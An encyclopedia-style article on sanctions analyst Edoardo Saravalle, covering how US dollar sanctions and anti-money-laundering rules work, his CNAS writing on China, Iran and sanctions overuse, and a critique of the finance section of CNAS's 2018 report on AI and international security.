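# Edoardo Saravalle: career and writing on sanctions, economic statecraft and artificial intelligence

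## Education, early jobs and the research post at CNAS

Edoardo Saravalle is an analyst of sanctions and other forms of economic statecraft, the use of economic tools such as trade rules and finance for foreign policy ends. In 2018 he was a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that studies defence and foreign policy. Most of his published work is about how the United States government uses the dollar to pressure foreign states, companies and individuals. He has written for *Foreign Affairs*, *Foreign Policy* and *The Atlantic*, according to his author page at Just Security, an online journal of national security law.

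He also co-wrote CNAS's report *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018) with five others. Three of them, Michael Horowitz, Gregory C. Allen and Kara Frederick, came from CNAS's technology programme, while Saravalle came from its programme on energy and economics. The report goes through possible uses of AI field by field, including the detection of illicit money. Banks do much of that work on the government's behalf, searching huge numbers of customers and payments for the few that matter. The passage on how AI might help them is the part of the report closest to Saravalle's own field.

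### From a history degree to oil deals

Saravalle studied history at the University of Pennsylvania. He graduated summa cum laude and was a member of Phi Beta Kappa, the academic honour society, according to his CNAS staff biography. He received the degree in 2015, according to the author's note to his 2022 law review article, *Recasting Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering*.

Before CNAS, he worked as an investment banker in the Houston office of Moelis & Company. His clients were oil and gas producers, pipeline and storage companies, refiners, and oilfield service contractors. He worked on mergers, acquisitions, restructurings, and deals to raise debt or sell shares.

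Saravalle's job in Houston dealt with how oil companies pay for their projects, which was useful background for work on sanctions. In 2014, after Russia used force in Ukraine, the US government limited the kinds of financing that American institutions could provide to certain Russian energy projects, rather than simply banning trade with Russia's oil industry. An analyst has to understand how oil companies fund their projects to judge how such a rule affects them.

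Saravalle's CNAS biography lists three other employers: the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning Washington think tank; the Foreign Policy Association, a non-profit that educates the public about world affairs; and the office of Jim Cooper, then a Democratic congressman from Tennessee. The biography gives no dates or job titles for these positions, so it is unclear where they fit in his career, and some may have been student positions.

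### The post at CNAS

Saravalle joined a programme that CNAS had recently renamed. In January 2015 the "Energy, Environment, and Security Program" became the "Energy, Economics, and Security Program" (CNAS, 2015). Its director, Elizabeth Rosenberg, had already written about how to lift sanctions on Iran if it agreed to a nuclear deal and about what the new sanctions on Russia would do to energy markets, so the new name matched existing work.

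In a longer statement on the change, CNAS (2015) said that economic statecraft included coercive tools, such as financial sanctions and export controls, and inducements, such as development aid and investment guarantees. The programme chose to begin with the coercive tools and also planned to study how energy sanctions affect markets. It brought in two adjunct fellows, Zachary Goldman and Peter Harrell, partly because they had worked with the banks and companies that carry out US financial policy day to day.

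Saravalle's work at CNAS covered the same two subjects: what shifts in energy markets mean for national security, and how the United States uses sanctions and other economic tools. Sanctions remained central to the programme after he left. Its later director, Emily Kilcrease, called economic statecraft and sanctions "core pillars" of its research when CNAS (2021) announced three new fellows. The programme's staff, who worked on AI in 2018, also take part in CNAS's more recent *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project, which spans four of the think tank's programmes.

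Saravalle's title at CNAS was "Researcher". CNAS uses this title, as did the European Leadership Network, a London-based security think tank, in a biography written while he still held the post. CNAS gave another staff member in the same programme the title "Research associate" in 2015, but none of Saravalle's biographies uses it for him.

The dates are harder to fix because the biographies give none. The firmest is July 2018, when CNAS published the AI report on the 10th and, a day later, released a podcast also called *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018). In it, Saravalle discussed the series with Frederick, Allen and another co-author, Paul Scharre. If he went to Moelis after graduating, which is likely but unconfirmed, the bank job and his arrival at CNAS fall within the three years before July 2018. His later record, which includes a fellowship with the Senate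 Banking Committee and two Columbia degrees in 2022, does not show when he left CNAS.

### How one dollar payment works

Financial sanctions are government bans on dealing with named people, firms, banks or states, and banks do most of the enforcing. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describe them as limits on buying or selling financial assets or on using financial services. Governments can also target the systems that carry international payments, whether for shares or for goods such as grain. Many governments impose financial sanctions, but American ones reach unusually far because dollar payments between two foreigners usually pass through American banks.

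The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago, offers a worked example. A company in Belarus sells fertilizer to a customer in Azerbaijan and sends the bill in dollars. Neither company's bank has an account at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Each instead keeps a dollar account at a large American bank, known as its correspondent bank. The Azerbaijani bank uses JPMorgan Chase, and the Belarusian bank uses Citibank. If the bill is for $1 million, the payment runs as follows:

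1. The buyer instructs its bank in Azerbaijan to pay. The bank takes $1 million from the buyer's account and sends a payment message to its correspondent, typically over SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries such messages between more than 11,000 institutions.
2. JPMorgan subtracts $1 million from the Azerbaijani bank's dollar account.
3. JPMorgan pays Citibank. Both have accounts at the Federal Reserve, so $1 million moves from one account to the other and the debt between them is settled for good.
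4. Citibank adds $1 million to the Belarusian bank's dollar account.
5. The Belarusian bank credits the fertilizer company.

The banks settle the payment on the books of American institutions, although the buyer, the seller and the fertilizer never enter the United States and no dollars travel to Minsk or Baku. Saravalle explains the mechanism with a similar case, a Middle Eastern oil producer selling to an Asian buyer. Such cases are common because so much of the world's business is done in dollars. He cites figures from around 2020 that put the dollar's share at roughly 40 percent of international payments, half of international trade, and nearly half of outstanding cross-border loans and international debt securities.

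### Where OFAC can stop the payment

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions. Much of its power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block the property of people and organisations. OFAC picks the targets, writes the detailed rules, keeps the blacklists and penalises violators. Its main list had fewer than 1,000 entries in 2000 and now has nearly 20,000, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

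In the fertilizer example, OFAC can intervene at steps 2 to 4, when American banks hold the money. JPMorgan and Citibank have to obey US law, so they check the parties to a payment against OFAC's list. If OFAC has blacklisted the Belarusian bank, Citibank must freeze any money that bank holds with it and would probably end the relationship. The fertilizer company could then no longer receive dollars by the short route, even though it has done nothing that OFAC objects to.

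The Belarusian bank may still be able to receive dollars through a longer chain of banks outside the United States, if they accept it as a customer. Each extra bank adds fees and checks, and ties up money that banks must deposit in advance. There is also a new risk that, without the Federal Reserve to settle the debt, one bank in the chain could fail while it still owes money to the next.

Iran ran into this problem when selling oil. For years, US rules had allowed "U-turn" payments, in which dollars for an Iranian sale to, say, a German customer passed briefly through an American bank and back to Europe. The US government began restricting Iranian banks' access to dollars in 2006 and revoked the U-turn permission in 2008. Since buyers mostly pay for oil in dollars, these restrictions made it harder for Iran to sell its oil. Saravalle points out that the same ban would have had far less effect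 coming from a country without influence over the flow of dollars.

Keeping a payment out of New York does not always avoid American sanctions either. In 2019 OFAC penalised British Arab Commercial Bank over dollar transactions with Sudan that never cleared in the United States. The bank had made them from an account at another non-American bank, but it had topped up that account with transfers that passed through American banks or branches, and OFAC considered those transfers a sufficient link to the United States.

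### Secondary sanctions

If the two fertilizer traders settle in yuan instead of dollars and no American bank handles the payment, OFAC has no account to freeze. Secondary sanctions are meant for this situation: they are penalties threatened against foreigners who deal with a sanctioned party, even without a link to the United States. American officials can tell the Azerbaijani bank that if it keeps paying the blacklisted bank, in any currency, it will lose its own account at JPMorgan. The bank then has to weigh one customer's fertilizer purchases against all of its dollar business.

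Congress gave the Treasury a power of this kind against Iran in 2010. Banks around the world stopped dealing with Iranian banks, and when China's Bank of Kunlun did not, the Treasury cut it off in 2012. European governments have objected loudly to such sanctions. The European Union passed a law in 1996 that forbade its companies to comply with certain US sanctions, and it revived the idea in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran. The law had little effect. A 2019 study by the European Council on Foreign Relations, which Saravalle cites, found that no member state had investigated or penalised a company for leaving Iran. Most companies had left before American officials opened any case against them.

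Saravalle thinks the legal label "secondary sanctions" matters less than the diplomatic dispute over it suggests. OFAC's ordinary rules already let it blacklist anyone who gives "material support" to a sanctioned party, which could cover much of the same conduct. Banks also tend to overcomply. They fear fines or losing access to dollars, so they avoid business that sanctions still allow. A foreign company can therefore lose its bank without any threat of secondary sanctions.

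### What AML/CFT rules add

Alongside sanctions, banks must follow rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, known as AML/CFT rules. In the United States, these began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and another Treasury office, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, administers them. Banks' main duties are to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

The two sets of rules require different checks on the same payment. For sanctions, Citibank compares names with a list. For AML/CFT, it has to understand what sort of bank its Belarusian client is and notice when a payment looks wrong. A $1 million payment for fertilizer might match no name on any list but still deserve a report if the seller had never before sold more than a few thousand dollars' worth. Both checks produce alerts that bank staff must investigate, and an alert that proves harmless is called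 a false positive. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, fourteen institutions reported spending a combined $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering compliance.

At first these rules mostly concerned drug money and tax evasion at home. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress turned them towards terrorism and made them much stronger. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury Secretary label a foreign bank, or a whole country, a "primary money laundering concern" and forbid American banks to keep correspondent accounts for it. The Treasury applied the label to the Pacific island state of Nauru in 2002 over its offshore banks, and in 2005 to Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macao, as part of a crackdown on North Korea's finances. A bank that depends on international payments can fail if it loses those accounts. In practice this is the same punishment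 as in the Iran law of 2010, which is why Saravalle treats sanctions and AML/CFT rules as two branches of one system.

### What happens to banks under sanctions

The Becker Friedman Institute summarises research that measured the effect of sanctions by tracking which banks hold accounts with which others. Among targeted banks that reported any correspondents, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87 percent before sanctions to 28 percent afterwards. Those that kept some access to dollars typically needed about a third more links to reach banks in their main trading partners. Sanctions therefore do not cut off dollar access completely, but they probably make payments slower, more expensive and riskier.

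The same researchers looked at unsanctioned banks in Russia, Belarus, Myanmar and Kyrgyzstan, where many other banks were under sanctions. These banks could in principle have picked up the sanctioned banks' dollar business, but they lost dollar connections too, probably because foreign banks preferred to avoid the whole country. Many turned to China's currency, the yuan. In 2021 the yuan almost never offered the shortest payment route from Belarus to banks abroad, but by 2025 it did so for about 20 percent of those banks, more than the dollar alone. Outside the four heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share of shortest routes rose by only about one percentage point over the same period.

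## Sanctions writing at CNAS with Elizabeth Rosenberg and others

In 2018 Saravalle and his colleagues at CNAS were already writing about whether American sanctions would push other countries away from the dollar. His CNAS page lists four shorter pieces from around that year, all with co-authors. Elizabeth Rosenberg, the programme's director, co-wrote two of them and a longer report on China.

Rosenberg had worked on sanctions in government. She was a senior adviser at the Treasury from May 2009 to September 2013, according to the biography in *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal* (2019), a CNAS report she wrote with Jordan Tama. She first advised the assistant secretary for terrorist financing and financial crimes, then the under secretary above that office. In those years the Treasury began cutting off foreign banks that dealt with Iran. *America's Use of Coercive Economic Statecraft* (2020),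 a CNAS task force report, was written mainly by Rosenberg and Peter Harrell. She later returned to the Treasury under President Joe Biden as assistant secretary for terrorist financing and financial crimes.

Rosenberg was already worried about the future of sanctions before she worked with Saravalle. In *Economic Statecraft*, Rosenberg and Goldman (2015) warned that changes in the structure of international finance could make sanctions harder to use and that court challenges could weaken them.

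### The report on Chinese coercion

Rosenberg and Saravalle's main joint report, written with Harrell, was *China's Use of Coercive Economic Measures* (2018), which examined China's pressure on other countries. It drew mainly on nine cases since 2010. China acted alone in seven and joined a wider international campaign in the other two.

They found that China worked very differently from the United States, which publishes its sanctions so that a target knows what it has been accused of and which rule applies. Chinese officials usually avoided any legal link between the dispute and the punishment. Instead, customs officers inspected a country's goods more often, health inspectors found problems with its food, state media encouraged a boycott, or officials pressured a particular company. Because the government could deny that it was punishing anyone, it could raise or lower the pressure without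 publicly backing down.

In all seven cases where China acted alone, it targeted a democracy. The authors thought that Beijing picked groups with enough political influence to demand a change of policy, even if they had no part in the policy that offended it. The disputes were usually about territory and sovereignty. China punished the Philippines for challenging its claims at sea, and Norway after the dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize. By early 2018 it was also targeting individual companies, including U.S. airlines that listed Taiwan as a separate country.

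Nine cases are enough to describe these methods but too few to show how often they work. Deniable pressure is also hard to count because outsiders may never learn that a government gave way after a few delayed shipments.

The authors wanted the US government to study where it and its partners were vulnerable and to share information with allies. They suggested that Congress strengthen the laws against foreign boycotts and consider compensating the targets of Chinese pressure to blunt its effect. They advised companies to spread their sales and suppliers across more countries.

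Ratner (2018) cited the report in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that July. The report forecast that China might make some of its coercion formal, particularly if it adopted a planned export control law, while still relying mostly on informal measures. China passed that law in 2020, and Medeiros and Polk (2025) write that Chinese economic statecraft has changed since 2018.

### "America Is Addicted to Sanctions"

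Two months later, Saravalle and Neil Bhatiya, a research associate in the same programme, criticised American sanctions in *America Is Addicted to Sanctions. Time for an Intervention* (2018). *The Atlantic* published the article on August 6, the day the first of the renewed US sanctions on Iran took effect.

They began with a speech that Jack Lew, then Treasury Secretary, had given in March 2016. Lew argued that sanctions hurt because they cut a target off from the world's largest economy and most important financial centre. If the United States imposed sanctions too readily, other countries would look for partners elsewhere, and the threat of being cut off would frighten them less. He therefore wanted to reserve sanctions for significant threats to national security.

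Saravalle and Bhatiya thought both the president and Congress had ignored this advice. Since the speech, the United States had brought back broad sanctions on Iran, expanded those on Russia and Venezuela, and run a "maximum pressure" campaign against North Korea. It had also sanctioned Turkish officials over the detention of an American pastor. Saravalle and Bhatiya objected to the number and severity of the measures and to the motives behind them. They thought sanctions worked best when several countries joined together over a clearly stated security problem, but that an isolated United States was now using them to express displeasure, often for domestic political reasons.

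UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, summarized an *Atlantic* column that is very likely this one. According to the summary, the columnists also discussed how sanctions end, using those on Russia as their example. The United States imposed them in 2014 over Ukraine, and a year later officials tied their removal to the Minsk II peace plan, which required a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons, among other steps. In April 2018, when the Treasury sanctioned several Russian oligarchs, it added complaints about Syria, election meddling and cyberattacks. The columnists agreed that these acts deserved a response, but worried that Russia no longer had a clear list of steps that would get the sanctions lifted, and so had less reason to take any of them.

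The number of sanctions was growing. A month later, Harrell wrote in *Foreign Affairs*, in *Is the U.S. Using Sanctions Too Aggressively?* (2018), that by the law firm Gibson Dunn's count the Trump administration had added nearly 1,000 names to the sanctions lists in 2017, almost 30 percent more than the Obama administration in its last year. But the Obama administration had added nearly three times as many names in its last year as in 2009. In an October 2021 review, the Treasury found an almost tenfold increase since September 11, 2001, according to The Bulwark's *America Is Addicted to Sanctions*, and warned that relying on sanctions too much could have serious unintended consequences.

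These counts show that Washington was using sanctions more, the first step in Lew's argument, but not that other countries were leaving the dollar as a result.

### Iran and the article in Foreign Policy

Rosenberg and Saravalle discussed that second step in *China and the EU Are Growing Sick of U.S. Financial Power*, published in *Foreign Policy* on November 16, 2018. The United States had just imposed its harshest sanctions yet on Iran, and European governments were openly looking for ways around them.

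The authors expected these efforts to fail, and events that year show why. Regardless of their governments' views on Iran, companies began to comply soon after President Donald Trump announced in May that the sanctions would return. They were already leaving Iran when the European Union revived its law against complying.

Rosenberg and Saravalle were more worried about less publicized developments, which they thought were already eroding American financial power and might eventually make aggressive sanctions untenable. Rosenberg's other work suggests what some of these developments likely were. In April 2019 she and Harrell published a CNAS report on financial technology and the future of American economic pressure. She also spoke at the Center for the National Interest's *U.S. Financial Power, Europe and China*, which covered China's attempts to get more foreigners to use the yuan.

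The 2019 report was less pessimistic in one respect. It concluded that governments' choices would matter most. The United States had lasting strengths, but bad decisions in Washington, combined with determined policies abroad, could still wear down its power. The law firm WilmerHale reproduced this conclusion in *Economic Dominance, Financial Technology and the Future of US Economic Coercion* (2019). Saravalle himself revised the 2018 warning in 2020, after looking more closely at the Federal Reserve.

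Another article, "The Trump administration's Iran strategy may be high-cost, low-return", is by Rachel Ziemba, Saravalle and Rosenberg. CNAS lists it without a date, below the *Atlantic* article. The list appears to run from newest to oldest, so the Iran article probably came out before August 2018.

Saravalle wrote "Uncharted Waters" with Julia Solomon-Strauss and Claire Groden. Its place in the list suggests a date between August and November 2018, but CNAS names no outlet and gives no summary, and the title does not make the subject clear. CNAS also does not identify any of the articles on his page as his contribution to *Foreign Affairs*.

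### What became of INSTEX

Europe's best-known attempt to get around the sanctions was INSTEX, a company that France, Germany and Britain set up in January 2019 to let firms trade with Iran without sending money across its border. If a German firm sold medicine to Iran and a French firm bought Iranian pistachios, the French firm would pay the German one, and in Iran the medicine importer would pay the pistachio exporter. Both sellers would be paid without using dollars or an American bank.

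The scheme could work only if European firms bought enough from Iran to balance what others sold there, but few wanted to risk their American business by trading with Iran. INSTEX completed a single transaction, for medical goods, in early 2020. Its shareholders decided to close it in 2023, which bore out Rosenberg and Saravalle's view of the open European effort.

### The dollar since 2018

Their other prediction, of a quieter decline, is harder to judge. Commentators follow most closely the dollar's share of foreign exchange reserves, the foreign money and securities that central banks hold. In a November speech reported in the Chinese press (Ran, 2026), Beth Hammack, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, said this share had fallen from close to 72 percent at the start of the century to about 57 percent in mid-2026.

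The dollar's share of reserves has changed little recently. It fell from 58.4 to 56.4 percent during 2025 and recovered to 57.1 percent in early 2026, according to the Chinese financial site CFi (2026), which also reported little change after adjusting for exchange rates. If the dollar weakens against the euro, its share of reserves falls even if no central bank sells anything. The share fell again in the second quarter of 2026, to 56.7 percent, according to International Monetary Fund figures reported by EconoTimes (2026). Central Banking (2026) attributed that fall to a rise in euro holdings.

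Brad Setser and Alex Etra think these quarterly figures get far too much attention. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), they note that official dollar reserves have barely changed in ten years. Governments have instead built up foreign assets in state banks and pension funds, which the reserve figures leave out. Japan's government pension fund, for example, holds $986 billion in foreign assets, almost as much as the country's $1.1 trillion in reserves. The dollar's share of reserves can therefore fall while a country's public institutions hold as many dollars as before.

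Reserves are also an indirect measure of the power to impose sanctions. OFAC can stop a fertilizer sale because the buyer and seller need a dollar payment, whatever their central banks hold. The dollar still looks very strong in this kind of everyday use. In *Exorbitant Pillage*, Brainard (2025) wrote that the dollar was on one side of roughly 90 percent of currency trades, and that companies priced 74 percent of trade in Asia in dollars. The Becker Friedman Institute's figures on payment routes show a real shift to the yuan in countries that heavy sanctions have already pushed out of the dollar, but so far hardly any elsewhere.

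There are signs that this could spread. In June 2026 OMFIF, a think tank for central banks and public investors, published a survey in which more central banks planned to cut their dollar reserves over the next decade than to increase them. Al Bilad (2026), a Bahraini newspaper, reported that this was the first such result in the survey and that it came amid growing concern about political risk. But these are ten-year plans, and political risk covers more than sanctions. In *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide*, a 2026 paper, Peez does blame heavy-handed sanctions under four presidents for a retreat from the dollar, though he says the retreat is growing slowly.

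In *Network and Structural Power*, Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who has long studied sanctions, accepts that the United States still has more power over the world's economic networks than any other country. But he argues that it is damaging that power by using it against its allies. In 2018, when Washington used tariffs against its allies far less than it does now, Saravalle and Bhatiya made a similar point about an isolated United States.

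### The case for heavy sanctions

Critics usually complain that sanctions seldom work. *The United States of Sanctions* (Drezner 2021) reports that they win concessions only a third to a half of the time, even by the most generous academic estimate. Defenders can reply that half would be a good result when the main alternative is often war or doing nothing, and that concessions are not the only aim. Peez notes that sanctions have a better record of limiting what a target can do, and that Russia's army is arguably fighting less effectively because of them.

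If a government backs down when Washington merely threatens sanctions, the United States gets what it wants without having to impose them. Peez finds that sanctions have a somewhat better record when threats are included. This is an argument for using sanctions often, since foreign leaders will take a threat more seriously if they have seen the United States carry out others. Saravalle and Bhatiya feared that other countries would learn from each use to protect themselves. Both can be true, with frequent use making threats more credible at first and leaving other countries better protected years later.

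A writer in Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, went further and argued that many American sanctions are too weak for their purpose. The United States once used sanctions for limited ends, such as shaming officials or keeping money from terrorist groups, but now wants them to change foreign leaders' minds about their most important policies. A ban on a few officials or one industry will not do that, so sanctions have to severely damage the whole economy. On this view, the long sanctions lists are a sign of too many half-measures.

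Sanctions on Iran provide evidence for both sides. Severe sanctions that the United States and Europe imposed together helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal. This is the model Saravalle and Bhatiya had in mind, in which several countries make one clear demand. The 2018 sanctions showed that the United States could inflict great economic harm without European help, because European companies complied anyway, but they did not bring a new deal. Drezner (2022), in *How not to sanction*, treats them as a catastrophic failure. In early 2026, an analysis from the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, still described the pressure on Iran as working, although it acknowledged that Iran had large amounts of highly enriched uranium.

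The United States and Israel went to war with Iran that year, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil supplies. Peez writes that in mid-May the Trump administration temporarily allowed purchases of Russian and even Iranian oil to contain the costs. American officials loosened two of their most important sets of sanctions because of the oil market, even though the dollar was still dominant.

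## The 2018 report on AI and international security

In July 2018, between the report on Chinese coercion and the *Atlantic* article, Saravalle published *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* with Horowitz, Scharre, Allen, Frederick and Anthony Cho. The subject was outside his usual field. The report was the second in a CNAS series, after *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a June primer that explained machine learning to policymakers, and before *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

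The first half of the report covers direct uses of AI in security, including cyberattacks, propaganda, finance, war, intelligence, border control and diplomacy. The authors gave short examples of each without trying to be complete. The second half covers indirect effects on economies and politics. The authors combined estimates of which tasks machines could take over with data on workers' ages, and concluded that automation would hit the youngest American workers hardest. They also feared that convincing forgeries would make audio and video recordings useless as proof.

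"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" urged the US government to adopt AI quickly across all its departments. But it warned that many AI systems had serious weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. It advised the government to make its tools robust against manipulation and to have "red teams", which play the attacker, test them before use.

### Saravalle's part in the report

On its website, CNAS credits the report to all six authors without attributing sections to individuals. Saravalle was the only author from the energy and economics programme, so he probably wrote most of the passage on finance, "Economic and Financial Tools of Statecraft". Cho could also have written it. He later worked on international economics at the National Security Council, and before that he appears to have advised the Treasury's assistant secretary for terrorist financing, the post Rosenberg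 held under Biden.

The July 11 podcast does little to settle the question. CNAS describes it as a discussion of the basics of AI and its impact on national security, and offers no transcript. Saravalle made no known later statements on AI. None of the five articles on his CNAS page is about AI, and his Just Security biography mentions only sanctions and economic statecraft. The finance passage is therefore the best evidence of what he thought about AI, though his co-authors may have shaped it.

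### Useless alerts and rising costs

The passage starts with the poor results of the stricter rules adopted since 2001. The United Nations estimated that law enforcement seized only 1 percent of criminal money, and one study found that 80 to 90 percent of suspicious activity reporting had no value. Meanwhile, compliance costs rose by over 20 percent at most banks between 2011 and 2017.

The report raised concerns about costs partly because governments depend on banks' cooperation. If checks became cheaper, large banks would stay willing to do them, and small banks in risky countries could afford checks that only multinational banks could pay for in 2018. Criminals would then have fewer easy ways into the financial system. Automation could also monitor every threat at once, so a bank would not have to shift attention from Iran to North Korea whenever the US government changed its priorities.

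AI was supposed to save money mainly by reducing false positives. A bank might, for example, flag a payment because it involves a "high-risk" country. If software found a more precise warning sign, the bank could stop flagging the many harmless customers there.

Suppose a bank's system raises 1,000 alerts and 850 of them are useless, the middle of the range in that study. If a better system removes half of the useless ones, staff have 575 alerts to check, of which 150 are useful, and the useful share rises from 15 to 26 percent. This saves a lot of work, but the bank has found no crime that it would otherwise have missed. It will find more only if its staff spend the time saved on harder cases, and a bank worried about costs may employ fewer people instead.

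The share of alerts that are useful can improve while detection gets worse. If the new system also wrongly discards 15 of the 150 useful alerts, the share is still 24 percent, but the bank catches less crime than before.

Banks were already trying this when the report came out. In the Atlantic Council's *Big Data* (2017), the Institute of International Finance, an industry body, described members that used machine learning to detect complex fraud and reduce false alerts. Eight years later, the overall results still looked poor. *Working together to ensure financial integrity*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, cited an estimate that authorities intercept and recover less than 1 percent of dirty money. Europol, the European Union's police agency, puts the figure below 2 percent.

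Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so these estimates are too rough to show a trend. They also measure the end of a long process. A bank can send an excellent report that leads to no seizure if the police lack the staff to follow it up. That may help explain why, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow Economy*, a study of 85 countries from 2012 to 2023, AI seemed to support financial integrity in well-governed countries but not everywhere.

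### Looking for unusual behaviour

The report also expressed hope that AI would find crime that existing checks missed. It gave the example of a compliance technology company whose system linked changes in a user's browser language to a type of fraud. Financial investigators did not normally look at browser settings. But the report did not include the number of honest customers who had changed the same setting, as migrants and bilingual people often do. Without that number, a bank cannot tell whether the clue would reduce its false positives or add to them.

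The June primer explains one way for software to find such clues. The software groups transactions by features such as time, amount and sender, then picks out those that fit no group. This is called unsupervised learning, because nobody has to tell the software beforehand which transactions are criminal. In supervised learning, people train it on examples already labelled as criminal or innocent.

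The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England from June 2025, compared the two methods. Because no suitable set of real payments existed, the researchers built an artificial one, modelled on Britain, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions in a year. They hid 2,000 money laundering schemes of ten types among the transactions. About 1 percent of the accounts were illicit, and each model had to flag the 1 percent that looked most suspicious.

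Unsupervised learning found 6 percent of the illicit accounts, and 92 to 95 percent of the accounts it flagged were innocent. Supervised learning found 39 percent of the illicit accounts. Even when the researchers left a type of scheme out of its training, the supervised model found 31 percent of the accounts involved in such schemes, compared with 5 percent for unsupervised learning. Many honest people do unusual things with their money, so software that detects only unusual activity will flag them too.

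This is evidence against the simplest version of the 2018 proposal, though not against AI in general. The results come from artificial data without business accounts, and experts designed the schemes. Supervised learning may also do worse in practice, because it needs confirmed cases and most financial crime is never detected.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to catch most criminals without flagging many innocent accounts. When the researchers flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5 percent were innocent. But those 500 were only the top 0.2 percent of the accounts they ranked, so the researchers missed most of the illicit ones. To find 51 percent of the illicit accounts, they had to flag so many that 73 percent of the flagged accounts were innocent.

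Some trials have produced leads. Intesa Sanpaolo's *AI and public-private cooperation to combat financial crime* describes a pilot in which the Italian bank worked with the authorities on an algorithm to detect false invoices. The algorithm identified over 30 potential tax fraud cases among more than 40,000 corporate customers in north-western Italy. These are the bank's own figures, and they are hard to judge without knowing how many customers the algorithm wrongly flagged or how many of the potential cases proved to be fraud.

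### Moving the algorithm instead of the data

Criminals often spread their money over several banks and countries, but privacy law can stop a bank from sharing customer data even with its own foreign branches. In 2018, Saravalle and his co-authors described a possible solution from Gary Shiffman, head of the data science company Giant Oak. A bank would train an algorithm on customer data in one country, then move the algorithm, but not the data, to another country and train it on local data there. They concluded that privacy limits would then no longer hamper the learning.

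That was too optimistic, because a trained model can reveal something about the records it learned from. Someone who can query it many times may be able to work out whether a particular person's data was among them, and some models can reproduce parts of that data. Engineers can reduce the leakage by adding random noise during training, but this usually makes the model less accurate. The June primer also notes that AI systems can fail outside the setting they were built for. For example, a large cash deposit may be a good warning sign in Sweden but a poor one in a country where most shops take only cash.

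Researchers still take the basic idea seriously. Li, Ranbaduge and Ng (2024), in *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*, describe the same problem of scattered data that institutions cannot easily share, and see promise in newer methods for privately matching records and training models. In Project Aurora, whose first phase ended in 2023, the BIS Innovation Hub studied joint analysis by several institutions. It found legal, technical and data protection obstacles and called for real-world trials.

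Project Hertha tested a more limited kind of sharing. The operator of a payment system, the network through which banks pay one another, can see transfers between all of them. In the experiment, the operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each account. It gave every account a risk score and passed the scores to the banks, which combined them with what they knew about their own customers.

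Banks found 44 percent of the illicit accounts on their own and 49 percent with the scores. For unfamiliar types of scheme, the figure rose from 33 to 41 percent. The BIS Innovation Hub called the overall improvement material but small. The banks had to learn from past cases when to trust the scores, and those that relied only on the scores did worse than they did with their own checks. The experiment covered one country, so it did not test the cross-border learning that Shiffman had in mind.

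Sharing remains difficult for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF (2026) lists sharing among the priorities of the British presidency, which runs until 2028.

### Innocent customers and unexplained scores

The finance passage treats false positives as a waste of time for banks and investigators, but they can harm customers much more. A bank may delay a suspected customer's payments or close their account. If the bank fears a fine, closing the account can be cheaper than investigating. Banks overcomply with sanctions for much the same reason.

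AI could reduce this harm if it made fewer mistakes. The Hertha researchers hoped for that, but they measured only whether the models flagged the right accounts, not what happened to the people behind them. Other proposals in the 2018 passage might make matters worse, such as using software to study a customer's social media and map the people they know from public photographs. Someone in a wedding photograph with a sanctioned businessman might then find it hard to open an account and never learn why.

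Regulators and banks have also tried to reduce the harm by changing what banks have to check. FATF (2025) revised its standards to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low, noting that about 1.4 billion people have no bank account. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, has since urged the industry to move resources away from low-value activity, according to AMLP Forum's *Wolfsberg Group puts proportionality at the centre of financial crime compliance*. A bank can do this without AI by dropping checks that rarely find anything.

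The 2018 passage also leaves out the problem of explaining why a model flagged an account. Bank staff need that explanation to investigate the account properly or write a useful report. In Project Hertha, deep learning models, which use large neural networks, scored more than twice as well as the best simpler model when used in the payment system to look for unfamiliar schemes, but they were harder to explain. Engineers can train a second model to estimate which features influenced the first, but an estimate may not be enough in court. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, from 2025, warns that evidence from an AI system loses value if nobody can explain or audit how the system reached its result.

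### Criminals who adapt

"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" predicted that the largest change would come from replacing fixed rules. American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the threshold was public, so a person with $45,000 in cash could stay below it by making five deposits of $9,000. According to the report, a system that kept learning could recognise such patterns, connect the people involved and perhaps stop the money from leaving the bank before the sums grew too large.

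Project Hertha partly supports this idea. Analysis of the whole payment network helped most with schemes that used many accounts at different banks, and it doubled detection accuracy for some of them. It was much less useful for schemes that used fewer accounts and a mix of payment methods, including cash, because cash deposits, which the $10,000 rule covers, do not pass through the network. Blocking payments automatically would also make each false positive more serious, since the customer's money would be stopped before anyone had reviewed the case.

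According to the report, adaptive systems could also help counter proliferation financing, the funding of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2018 FATF required banks to assess and respond to their own risks of money laundering and terrorist financing, but not of proliferation financing. The report linked this exemption to the cost of risk-based checks and suggested that AI could make it possible to extend them to proliferation financing.

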